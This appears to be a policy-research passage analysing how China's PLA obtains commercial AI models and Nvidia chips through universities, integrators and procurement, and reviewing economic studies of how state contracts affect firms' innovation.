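At least one blacklisted university with military links has obtained Nvidia H200 chips. A Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times in November 2026, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found that Northwestern Polytechnical University's management school bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan ($123,000) from a little-known local supplier. The university has been on the US Entity List since 2001. In January, its cybersecurity school had signed two seven-month rental contracts,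 each covering servers with eight H200s for about 441,000 yuan. The school wanted the servers to fine-tune AI models and to train them through reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good answers. Another institute at the university rented at least 24 older chips to simulate structures and the flow of fluids.

The university therefore paid about as much to own one H200 as to use eight of them for seven months. If each rental contract covered one server, the price was about 11 yuan per chip per hour. A supplier to the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences listed a rate of 10 yuan for a less powerful Nvidia chip, so Northwestern Polytechnical seems to have paid roughly the market rate.

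This suggests that China's shared computing power is not reaching these laboratories in the form they want. Northwestern Polytechnical is important enough to the PLA that it ought to have high priority on the national computing network. If its cybersecurity school could easily get time on modern chips through the network, it would have little reason to rent them one server at a time from obscure firms.

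The school may instead do most of its work on shared Chinese machines that never appear in its procurement records, and rent Nvidia chips only for software that runs best on them. Hunan University hosts the PLA's Tianhe-1, a much older supercomputer, so universities and the military have shared computers before. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its military, though Nvidia has an interest in saying so. The purchases are good evidence of unmet demand for one kind of chip, but weaker evidence of a general shortage of computing power.

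Universities may have had an advantage over companies in getting H200s, since Tom's Hardware reported in January 2026 that Beijing was limiting purchases to special cases such as university laboratories. In principle, a company short of chips could have sought a university partner. But universities have very few chips to share. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the arms industry. The true number is almost certainly higher, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the records, and sellers often hide them in large mixed orders. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) shows that the buyers were spread across six cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Kunming. Even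 if the real figure were 50 times as large, there would be fewer than 3,000 chips across the country, too few to be of much use to a company training a frontier model.

Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, points out that a small server with eight H200s is enough to adapt one of China's leading open-weight models for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. A Seven Sons laboratory could therefore pass a company's technology to the PLA without the company's involvement. The rental contracts for fine-tuning at Northwestern Polytechnical are consistent with this, but they don't specify the models or the purpose, and plenty of ordinary academic research also uses fine-tuning.

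### One campus, separate projects

In July 2026 ASPI added to its entries on Tianjin University a research centre that the university shares with a subsidiary of the missile maker CASIC. In November it added the university's new institute for embodied intelligence, the kind of AI that controls robots, along with 15 new joint laboratories. These additions make the university look like a good example of a link between companies and the military, but the entries do not show that the missile centre and the robotics institute share any staff, equipment or projects.

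Secrecy gives universities good reasons not to connect companies with their military research. A university with a clearance has to control who works on classified projects and who sees the results, so it can't freely let a company's engineers into a defence laboratory, and it may not even tell them that the laboratory exists. ASPI found that many defence laboratories at civilian universities have bland official names, and that Wuhan University's main list of laboratories left out one accused of carrying out cyberattacks for the PLA. An AI company could sponsor research at a university for years without learning about the defence work in the next building.

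Matching military contracts to researchers' careers by institution doesn't show whether the same departments were involved in both. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 military AI contracts and accounts for 53 of DeepSeek's early authors, but it has more than 140 institutes, and only 44 of its affiliates appear among the bidders in CSET's data. The researchers who joined DeepSeek may have come from institutes that never worked for the PLA. Tsinghua's seven contracts and 16 DeepSeek authors could also belong to separate departments.

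Joint publications are a popular way to look for closer contact, because a paper names its authors and their employers. They show that people worked on the same subject, but not that data, code or a usable product changed hands. China's nuclear weapons academy has published more than 1,500 papers with foreign co-authors since 2000, but this does not mean that the foreign universities are integrated with the Chinese nuclear programme. A count of papers would also miss secret joint work.

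The better evidence that universities link companies and the military concerns individual people. A professor who works on both defence and commercial projects can't use classified data in the commercial work, but he brings what he has learned. Some academics also start companies. In 2019, the dean of computer science at UESTC, a university with at least seven defence laboratories, also ran a firm that supplied video surveillance to the authorities in Xinjiang. Baiyang, the sonar start-up with staff from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a similar case on the military side. McFaul and colleagues also note that iFlytek, whose former subsidiary sells AI to the PLA, has links to the Academy.

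In most of these cases, expertise passes from a university or state institute to a specialised company, and from there to the security forces. Contract data would miss most of these links because only the company's name appears on award notices. There is much less evidence that leading AI companies' technology reaches the PLA through university laboratories. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua, comes closest to linking all three sectors. But people linked to a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu at its own headquarters, and there is no sign that they needed Tsinghua to introduce them.

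## How military units obtain commercial models and chips

A military unit can usually get a commercial AI model without a university introducing it to the developer. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so the unit can hire another company to install one, and the developer may never find out. Most documented cases of commercial language models in the PLA seem to fit this pattern.

### From release to closed network

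In June 2026 Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) published the weights of its model GLM-5.2. Three weeks later CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, finished assessing it and judged that it had probably been the most capable open-weight model at its release. Any PLA unit with enough chips could have been using it since then.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data. Someone who has only the weights can run the model and train it further, but can't check the data it learned from. This is a drawback for military users, because somebody may have planted faults in that data.

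An integrator then builds a working system around the model. It supplies the servers, installs the model and connects it to the unit's files. It can adapt the model in two main ways. It can leave the weights alone and add a search tool, which finds relevant documents and passes them to the model with each question. Or it can fine-tune the model by continuing its training on examples of the task, which costs more because it takes more chips and a supply of good examples. Recorded Future (2025), an American security company, thinks the PLA and the arms industry are probably concentrating on fine-tuned models for intelligence work, because they have seen the limits of general ones.

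Finally, the unit runs the system on its own closed network, and no questions or answers go back to the developer.

American companies use Chinese models in much the same way. Airbnb runs a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States for customer support. It told congressional investigators that it had neither paid a Chinese developer nor made a commercial agreement with one, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A PLA unit's use of Qwen is, on its own, no better evidence of a partnership with Alibaba than Airbnb's is.

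The PLA has used American models too. Recorded Future thinks it very likely that the PLA and the arms industry have built intelligence tools on models from Meta and OpenAI. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). These American companies presumably want nothing to do with the PLA, so the PLA's use of a Chinese model is very weak evidence that the Chinese developer wanted to help it.

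### DeepSeek in the PLA's notices

PLA units have asked for DeepSeek's models by name more often than any others. In an October 2025 study, the Jamestown Foundation found dozens of such requests over six months and reported that private companies won most of the contracts to build the tools. The foundation suggests this is because private firms react faster than state-owned ones. Another possible reason is that these contracts are mostly small and quick, the kind private firms tend to win anyway. State firms still receive most of the money across all the PLA's published AI contracts.

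The dozens of PLA notices that name DeepSeek are a tiny share of the total. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the PLA's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Datenna has collected only about 850,000 PLA records since 2020, so the daily figure may include much more than new purchases. But even by Datenna's lower count, only about one notice in a thousand would name DeepSeek.

A count of notices that name a model will miss a lot of use. A unit can ask for "a large language model" and leave the choice to the supplier. A company can also adapt and rename a downloaded model and put it inside another product without disclosing its origin, according to the foreword to a report that the House Homeland Security Committee published in November 2026. The notices are therefore better evidence of which models the PLA likes than of how much it uses them.

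Reuters received the Jamestown study before publication and checked part of it. The check supports the study's main finding, that PLA units were asking for DeepSeek. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek models and only one that mentioned Qwen. It could not verify all of Jamestown's tenders, so the check does not confirm the study's totals. Reuters also found demand for Huawei's chips, but could not confirm a Jamestown researcher's claim that the PLA was turning to contractors that use only Chinese hardware.

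DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. Willing support would mean that the company did more than publish its model weights, but none of the tenders that Reuters describes shows that it did.

The state conglomerates can download the same models as everyone else. In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's technology and can carry out combat-support operations on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek had released R1, the model that made it famous, only the month before, so NORINCO probably added DeepSeek to an existing design at a late stage, perhaps partly for publicity. A senior engineer at an AVIC aircraft institute has also said that his team uses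 DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

### What PLA researchers think of the model

Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology are among DeepSeek's strongest supporters. They claim in one paper that DeepSeek's design uses about 40 percent less energy in training than models in the class of GPT-4. According to another Chinese paper, DeepSeek is about an eighth of GPT-4's size, small enough for platforms such as drones.

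These are weak arguments for military use. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or training energy, so both comparisons rest on outside estimates. Training energy also doesn't matter to a unit that downloads a finished model. DeepSeek's full-sized 2025 models have 671 billion parameters and need a whole server of AI chips, so a drone could carry only a much smaller related model, which would be considerably less capable.

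The critics also make some mistakes. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and the two models are the same size. Yet experts at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy, as the Jamestown Foundation summarises their work, think R1 is too big for small autonomous platforms and recommend the "more compact" V3. A more worrying complaint is that V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluations by defence institutes, which used only small samples, also found that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress.

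The most quoted performance figure comes from researchers at Xi'an Technological University, who said in May 2025 that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The 48-hour estimate is odd because it gives the planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is hardly enough time to read one. The system would have spent about five milliseconds on each, so an ordinary simulation probably did most of the computation, with DeepSeek helping to set it up or explain the results. The figure measures only speed, so it doesn't show whether the assessments were right.

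### The rise and ban of 100 Trust

Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a Taiyuan company with 266 employees, is the best-known of the integrators. The Jamestown Foundation describes it as the only wholly private firm in *xinchuang*, an official programme to replace foreign information technology with Chinese products. It has clearance for classified projects and builds mainly on Huawei's processors and AI chips. Its customers include state-owned financial firms, the PLA and the rocket maker CASC, and its defence contracts are worth tens of millions of yuan.

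On paper, 100 Trust is the kind of private supplier that military-civil fusion is meant to produce. The company says Xi Jinping has looked at its products three times. But on 8 February 2026 the Cyberspace Force's procurement department announced that 100 Trust had submitted falsified material in a bid, and banned it from all military purchasing for a year. The ban also covers its legal representative and the agent who handled the bid.

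Charles Sun, in a *Diplomat* article reprinted by QOSHE, reads the case as a sign of "procurement theater", in which suppliers overstate their abilities because demand has outrun the supply of competent firms. This is plausible, but Sun does not report what 100 Trust falsified, which could have been a claim about its technology, a tax certificate or a reference from an earlier customer. He also calls such violations common in PLA procurement, so the case is weaker evidence about AI in particular. The buyer did catch the company, so the checks worked in this case.

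Sun credits 100 Trust with some of the PLA's largest contracts for integrating DeepSeek, but according to the Jamestown Foundation, its large defence contracts were all for AI hardware. A company can deliver a good server with a free model installed without knowing much about training models. If many integrators are like this, the PLA can get models quickly through them, but not people who can improve those models.

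The ban probably did little to limit the PLA's access to DeepSeek, since any other cleared integrator can install the same weights. Changing suppliers would have been much harder for a unit that depended on a developer's private model.

### What the House committees found

Two committees of the US House of Representatives wrote the report with the foreword on renamed models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the report mainly concerns American companies that put Chinese open-weight models into their consumer products. The committees' Republican chairmen want the government to restrict such models, so they have a reason to stress the models' military connections. But the notices they found are quite similar to those that McFaul and Bresnick had described in April. In the table, the entries for 2025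 come from McFaul and Bresnick, and the others from the House report as IANS describes it.

| Date of notice | Models named | What the unit wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model to adapt and run on a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range in Anhui province |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, question answering, and analysis of flight paths and images |
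| January 2026 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek | A cyber training range |

The PLA was already looking at commercial models before R1 made DeepSeek famous, as the first notice shows. In the May 2026 request, which was for comments and not yet for bids, the unit asked for four model families at once so that it wouldn't depend on any single developer. This is easy when all the models are free to download. Reuters had earlier found only one tender that mentioned Qwen, so the request also shows that the PLA's interest has since spread well beyond DeepSeek.

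Both cyber ranges are networks on which personnel practise, and under both notices the model would help attack and penetrate systems. The notices appeared more than a year apart but use the same two phrases to describe this work. Perhaps one unit copied another's wording, or the PLA advertised the same project twice, in which case a count of notices would overstate the number of projects. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

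### Visitors at Zhipu

The committees identify the visitors to Zhipu's Beijing headquarters as people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, whose work they understand to include signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase usually means that the information is plausible and credibly sourced, but that analysts have not corroborated it enough to be sure.

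The annex on Zhipu fills less than a page in the version published by the House Homeland Security Committee. A classified annex follows, so the committees may know more than they have made public. The public information about the visits shows that the two sides had contact, but not what came of it. The visitors might have wanted technical help with GLM, or they might have come to check the security of software that the PLA already uses.

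In 2025 the United States restricted Zhipu's access to American technology, alleging that the company had helped China's military with AI research. Zhipu replied that the decision "lacked factual basis" and would not substantially affect its business, according to The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*. That reply came before the House report and does not address the visits.

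The same Bloomberg article reports that four of Zhipu's founders worked from 2018 to 2021 on a research project partly funded by a Beijing institute that Britain's MI5 has tied to China's main civilian spy agency. The project analysed social media to detect events and map people's connections. Bloomberg could not establish what the founders knew about the institute, and China's embassy in London called MI5's allegations baseless. The money came from the intelligence side of the state, not the PLA, so the project does not confirm the committees' reading. But it suggests that the founders' research ties to the security services date back to at least 2018.

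The visits are also a reason to doubt that open weights give the PLA everything it wants, because a cyber unit would have little need to keep visiting the developer's office if downloading the model were enough.

### Chips a few at a time

A unit that has downloaded a model still needs hardware to run it. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests from 2023 to 2026 for advanced US-designed AI hardware. In one, from May 2025, a PLA research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the US government does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. The laboratory wanted them for research on modelling electromagnetic and infrared signals, using a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion.

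These details give a rough idea of the laboratory's plans. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the DeepSeek model would need about 140 gigabytes of memory and the Qwen model about 64, so three H100s, with 80 gigabytes each, could hold both. With sixteen, the laboratory could also fine-tune the models or run many experiments at once, but it could not train a competitive model of its own, which takes thousands of chips. The DeepSeek model is probably a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek retrained on R1's answers, so the laboratory probably wanted to run a partly American model on American chips.

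Other requests were also modest. In July 2025 a unit wanted a server with H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, an article in The Wire China, describes a signals-intelligence unit in Nanjing that added four Nvidia workstations to a contract to build a facility. Another unit, in Guangdong, ordered 780,000 yuan ($117,000) of accelerators from a company that was then an Nvidia partner.

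WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which announces Costello's study of procurement records, reports that more than 540 of the records name a particular chip. The A100 appears in 177 of them, more than any other model, although the United States banned its sale to China in October 2022. The H100 appears in 58.

The announcement's title overstates the evidence. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) points out that the records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips but do not document the final delivery. Some bids failed and the buyers had to advertise them again in another form, so two records may concern the same chips. Costello nevertheless told the newspaper that the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the PLA. The records can't show how many chips arrived,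 but it seems very likely that some did, because buyers seldom return to the same market for six years if they receive nothing.

Nvidia's spokesperson dismissed the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The company has a point about scale, since the PLA's requests are much smaller than the 100,000 or more chips that Nvidia says the most advanced AI systems run on. But units that only adapt models others have trained need far fewer chips.

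### Why don't the units share?

These small, separate purchases may mean that the PLA shares its computing power poorly, much as Northwestern Polytechnical's rentals may have been a sign that the national network wasn't serving universities well. This is an inference from buying patterns, because none of the records describes how the PLA divides up its existing machines.

Secrecy is a good alternative explanation for why units buy their own chips. A unit that works with classified data on a closed network can't send that data to a shared cluster unless the cluster has the same protection. A closed network lets the PLA use a company's model without the company's involvement, but each network then needs its own chips. A well-coordinated military with strict security might buy chips in much the same way.

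The PLA also makes some large purchases. WireScreen found that the National University of Defense Technology awarded a contract worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 nodes, or linked computers, which is about 835,000 yuan a node. Northwestern Polytechnical paid slightly more than that in 2026 for only two H200s, so the nodes probably contain few of the best chips. The cluster is still large, though, and the university could share it with other military users.

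Some units rent computing power. In July 2024 one asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia chips. A core-hour is one processor core running for an hour, so this was a fairly small job, equal to about 1,100 cores running for a year. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded the computing company Paratera a larger framework contract, worth 20 million yuan, for time on AI chips. At the roughly 10 or 11 yuan per chip-hour that universities faced in 2026, that would rent around 200 chips for a year.

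Rental is probably the best evidence here that computing power moves between companies and the military, though it does so through an ordinary market rather than the national network that Beijing has promoted. The companies that develop models may be customers of the same market. According to World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, CNN reported in December 2026 that Zhipu seemed to rely heavily on Nvidia chips, possibly through a Chinese cloud company. CNN has not confirmed which chips these were or whether Zhipu's access to them was legal. Zhipu's prospectus states that it has bought no restricted Nvidia chips since August 2023, but it may still have rented some. If both reports are right, the PLA and the developers are making the same scarce chips a little harder for each other to get.

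### Do open weights close the gap or hide it?

The gap between China's AI companies and its military may matter much less than it did. A unit can have one of the strongest open models within weeks of its release and replace it when a better one comes out. It doesn't need clearance for the developer's staff or an agreement about intellectual property. The developer doesn't have to decide whether to work with the PLA, so its fear of American sanctions isn't an obstacle. McFaul and Bresnick expect the PLA to benefit from civilian progress in AI through open models as well as contracts with private vendors.

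The other reading is that open weights only hide the gap between AI companies and the military. DeepSeek presumably learns a lot from its ordinary customers' complaints and questions, but it learns almost nothing from a PLA unit using its model on a closed network. When V3 gave a military researcher overly aggressive targeting advice, the complaint appeared in an academic paper. DeepSeek's engineers may never have read it, and without the military data they couldn't easily have fixed the problem. The next version may be better at mathematics and programming but still make the same mistake.

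Which reading is right probably depends on the job. Translating documents, writing software and drafting medical records are similar in civilian and military life, so a model that does them well for a company should do them well for a unit. The missing relationship matters very little to the PLA for these jobs, and much of what units have asked for is work like this. Recognising a submarine from sonar recordings and advising a commander are different, because the examples that would teach a model to do them are secret or don't exist. Somebody has to train the model on whatever the PLA does have, and in these cases that would be the integrator, whose skills are often unclear, or the unit itself. Universities with secrecy clearances may be better placed than either. None of the cases shows a leading developer doing this training.

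Beijing may soon limit which models developers can release openly. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to let developers release basic models freely, to require security reviews for frontier models, and to keep the most sensitive ones for domestic use. Foreign companies such as Airbnb would then lose access to the best Chinese models. The PLA would presumably keep access, but it could no longer get these models from public downloads, which foreigners could also use. Units would have to get the weights from the developer or through a government office, and the developers would then know that the PLA was using their models. The restrictions could therefore give the companies and the military more reason to deal with each other directly.

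## Statistical studies of how state ties affect companies' innovation

A government contract may bring a company data, money and a better reputation, or it may occupy engineers who would otherwise have improved its commercial products. Several teams of economists have tried to measure which effect is larger in China. Their best evidence is about police contracts. Studies of military-civil fusion are weaker, and they disagree about whether the policy increased innovation or only research spending.

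### Separating the contract from the company

A simple comparison of firms that work for the state with firms that don't is misleading, because good firms are more likely to win contracts. Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences instead, which compares how much two groups changed, such as firms that got a licence to supply the military and firms that did not.

| Average patents a year | Before | After | Change |
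|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that got a licence | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Firms that did not | 8 | 11 | +3 |

The licensed firms end up with five more patents a year than the others, but they started with two more. Their annual output rose by six patents, while the other firms' rose by three, so the estimated effect of the licence is three extra patents a year.

This is correct only if the licensed firms would also have gained three patents without the licence. Researchers call this assumption "parallel trends" and usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in earlier years. The check can't show whether a company applied for its licence because it was about to expand.

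The method can also count losses at unlicensed firms as gains at licensed ones. If the licensed firms had hired engineers away from the others, and each unlicensed firm had produced one fewer patent a year as a result, the licence would have added only two patents a year to each licensed firm's output.

### From police cameras to shop cameras

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) is the most careful study of this kind on Chinese AI. It matched 7,837 facial-recognition firms against almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Of these firms, 1,095 had won at least one. The main comparison covers about 900 whose first contract came from the police or another public security body.

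A facial-recognition firm needs many images of the same people from different angles, and the Chinese police have them. In 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The economists couldn't see which files each firm received, so they estimated how much data a contract offered from the number of high-resolution cameras per person that governments in the same prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) had already bought. They call a contract "data-rich" if its prefecture was above the median on this measure and "data-scarce" if it was below.

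The researchers measured innovation by counting the new software and major upgrades that each firm registered with the industry ministry. They then trained a small neural network on 13,000 hand-labelled products to sort the rest by type of customer. For example, a "visual recognition system for smart retail" was classed as a product for commercial buyers.

Both groups of firms had won public security contracts, so they should have gained some money, prestige and official contacts. The main difference should be how much data they got. Beraja and colleagues call this a triple-differences design, because it adds the comparison between data-rich and data-scarce contracts to the usual two. The table shows how many more products firms had released three years after their first contract, allowing for the industry's general trend.

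| First contract | Extra commercial products | Extra government products |
|---|---|---|
| Data-scarce | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Data-rich | 7.7 | 8.5 |
| Difference | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The 1.9 extra commercial products amount to about 20 percent of what these firms had produced before the contract. The 95 percent range is wide, from about 0.8 to 2.9. The estimate is 1.0 after one year, falls to 0.5 after eighteen months and then climbs again. So there is good evidence that data-rich contracts helped, but the size of the benefit is less certain.

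The firms' commercial output rose even though they were also writing more software for the government, which could have taken engineers away from commercial work. It rose because a firm can use the same data more than once. A firm can train an algorithm on police video to follow a suspect from camera to camera, then use the footage or the trained algorithm to follow a customer around a shop.

Firms that won data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and moving large datasets, so they probably learned something from handling the video. But the estimate barely changed when the economists controlled for how much each firm stood to gain from this experience. They conclude that the data and the algorithms were important in themselves. The bidding fits this conclusion, since more firms competed for data-rich contracts and they offered lower prices, as one would expect if they saw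 the data as part of the payment.

The economists also tested several other explanations. The result holds when they exclude Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections matter most, and among firms whose first contract was outside their home province. It also holds for subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract. These subsidiaries had less prestige to gain from another one.

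The study's weakest part is its measures. A count of registered products doesn't show how good they are, although firms with more products did have higher market values. The neural network identified the customer correctly only about 72 percent of the time, but stricter sorting rules gave much the same result, so these errors are unlikely to explain the effect. A police force that has bought many cameras may also be a more demanding customer, which could improve a firm's products even if the firm never got to keep any data.

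State contracts may help the firms that win them without helping the industry as a whole. In a working-paper version, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) used a theoretical model to show that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth but also distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses. In the published article, they similarly warn that giving data to selected firms could discourage new ones from entering.

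### Private firms that joined the defence industry

The closest equivalent for the military is Yang and Liu's (2022) *Can Private Enterprises Improve Their Technological Innovation by Joining the Military Business?*, which studies private companies that obtained the PLA's supplier certificates. It uses data from 2001 to 2018 on private companies listed on China's stock markets, of which 107 had gained at least one of the four certificates and 1,328 had none. Yang and Liu counted a company as part of the military business for five years after it received its last certificate.

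Certification raised companies' research spending by about 2 percentage points of revenue, a large increase when the average was 5 percent. Certified companies also applied for about 27 percent more invention patents, which Yang and Liu calculate as a little over one extra application a year for an average firm. Invention patents are the hardest to get of China's three types. The number of easier patents, for minor improvements and designs, did not rise, and the increase in total patents was too small to distinguish from chance. This is evidence that the firms were not simply filing worthless patents to please officials.

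However, each extra percentage point of research spending went with about 1 percent more invention patents in the same year among certified firms, compared with about 7 percent more among other firms. The gap was somewhat smaller when Yang and Liu compared patents with research spending from two years before. They suggest that military technology is harder and takes longer to develop, and that researchers new to it need time to learn. Some inventions may also be secret and therefore missing from public patent counts.

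Yang and Liu's study is less convincing than the one on facial recognition by Beraja and colleagues. Beraja and colleagues compare each firm with its own past, which removes the effect of permanent differences between firms. Yang and Liu adjust for a company's industry, size, debt, profits and ownership, but not for everything else that makes one company better than another. They found no significant difference between certified firms and others in the eight years before certification, but with only 107 certified firms, they could have missed a real one. Secrecy kept them from finding more cases.

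Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *China's distinctive civil–military integration policy and firm innovation*, studied the policy more broadly. China made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. They treated this as a natural experiment, matched affected firms with similar unaffected ones, and compared how the two groups changed. Research spending rose here too, but the firms' innovation output and efficiency did not change significantly. The effect was mainly among large firms and those already in the military business. The policy helped firms form new partnerships but did not significantly deepen cooperation.

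Both studies found that spending rose, but their results on patents differ. The results don't necessarily conflict, since a company that went through four sets of approvals is likely to be more committed than one merely affected by a national strategy. The result on partnerships is probably the most relevant to how well the sectors work together. It fits the other evidence, where new contacts between companies and the military are much easier to find than joint projects.

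Industrial zones may have worked better. *China's Civil-Military Integration and Regional Defence Innovation* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) compared 31 provinces from 2005 to 2020 and found that the government's civil-military industrial zones increased the amount and quality of defence innovation and also benefited neighbouring provinces. But 31 provinces are a small sample, and the government would probably put such zones where it expected the defence industry to grow. The study also can't show whether the innovation came from newcomers or from state-owned conglomerates.

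Using listed companies' finances and case studies, Dupont-Sinhsattanak (2026) concluded in *Modernizing a giant* that military-civil fusion made state-owned arms makers more efficient and gradually let private firms in. But state-owned firms still get larger subsidies, and private companies mostly remain suppliers to the conglomerates. The policy may therefore have improved state-owned arms makers at least as much as it opened the market to private firms.

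It is harder to measure whether knowledge moves between the civilian and defence sectors. *Guns and butter*, an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, traces citations in both directions between civilian patents and 116,097 defence patents published between 2012 and 2022. By this measure, China produces large flows of knowledge between the two sectors, but inefficiently, and the American defence sector is better at drawing on civilian technology. A citation is only a rough sign that an engineer learned something, and the article calls the measure noisy.

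### When the state invests

Government money is a much more common tie than a defence contract. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces 1,863 government investment funds that had put $912 billion into Chinese firms by mid-2023, about 23 percent of it, or roughly $210 billion, into AI. The definition of an AI firm is broad, since Chinese registration records list 1.4 million of them, most of which are unlikely to be developing the technology.

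Government funds tended to choose companies that had produced less software than those private funds chose, but the government-backed companies then increased their output faster. Their smaller starting output may partly explain this, since a firm with two products can double its output by releasing two more. Private investors often followed the state's lead. Among AI firms that received both kinds of money, 71 percent got government investment first, according to *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on China's economy. SCCEI adds that it is unclear whether the extra innovation justifies the cost.

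The form of support seems to matter. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) studies a 2014 change in budget law that made it harder for cities to hand out subsidies. Cities that had relied more on subsidies turned to investment funds. They had fewer new companies than other cities, but the new ones were better financed. Patents, citations and private investment increased. In this case at least, state investment attracted private money instead of driving it away. The paper also cites cross-country research by Moretti and others, which found that government spending on defence research attracts private money too.

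Luong (2024), then an analyst at CSET, testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that subsidies and government investment funds are both prone to corruption, waste and poor coordination. She quoted a market research firm that found many regions were setting up AI funds despite having few local AI companies.

Private investors are also wary of the state. SCCEI's *Do China's Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?* reports that the average fund manager would give up nearly $70 million of investment to avoid government-linked capital, and that the best-performing private managers dislike it most. This is compatible with private investors following the state into a company, since they may value the government's approval of a start-up but not want an official involved in running their own fund. An AI company with plenty of private offers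 might also want to avoid state capital, in which case the strongest developers would be the least likely to accept close state ties.

### Would military contracts have the same effect?

There seems to be no study of how military contracts for generative AI affect the firms that win them. The best available estimate, from Beraja and colleagues, is for police contracts, and there are good reasons to doubt that the effect of PLA contracts would be as large.

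Faces look much the same in police and shop videos, but a sonar recording of a submarine has few commercial uses. Secrecy rules would also keep a company from reusing the recording or a model trained on it. The company could keep what its staff learned about handling large datasets, but that kind of learning explained little of the commercial gain in the facial-recognition study.

Facial recognition may be a special case even among civilian fields. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes institutional and technical obstacles that kept the government and private companies from sharing data efficiently in other fields.

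A military contract might still help a firm in other ways. Firms released about 5.8 more commercial products after a first police contract even when the contract was data-scarce. Part of that increase may be because firms win their first contract just as they start to grow, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison between data-rich and data-scarce contracts. But if the estimate is even partly right, a PLA contract that provided no usable data could still bring a firm cash and a reference for future customers, which would matter much more to a drone start-up than to Alibaba.

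Companies that develop language models train them largely on public text and code, so government data may be less valuable to them than police video was to facial-recognition firms. They also need a great deal of computing power. A company can use one dataset for two products at once, but a chip used for a military project can't train a commercial model at the same time. A study of firms from 2013 to 2019 would not capture this tradeoff.

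Patents are a poor measure of progress in this field too. DeepSeek's patent count, for example, would reveal very little about how good its models are. Chinese patents also have a reputation for quantity over quality, though this may be partly unfair to AI patents. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that stock markets in both countries value AI patents more highly than other patents. They also found that Chinese AI patents rely heavily on American frontier technology, while American AI patents rely much less on Chinese technology. More patents could therefore mean that Chinese firms are getting better at applying ideas from elsewhere, which is useful but different from advancing the frontier.

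Researchers could probably do a better study with existing records. They could look up the winners and losing bidders from the PLA's award notices in the software register that Beraja and colleagues used, and check whether the winners went on to release more commercial products. It would be harder to find out which contracts came with military data, because no public record indicates this for the PLA the way camera purchases did for the police.

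## Whether tighter coordination would speed up China's AI progress

Economists can estimate how a police contract affects one company, but they can't compare today's China with one in which DeepSeek, Tsinghua and the PLA all work to the same plan. The evidence on whether closer coordination would speed up China's AI progress is therefore indirect. Researchers also have to specify whether "progress" means how fast Chinese developers produce better frontier models or how fast the PLA puts AI to use.

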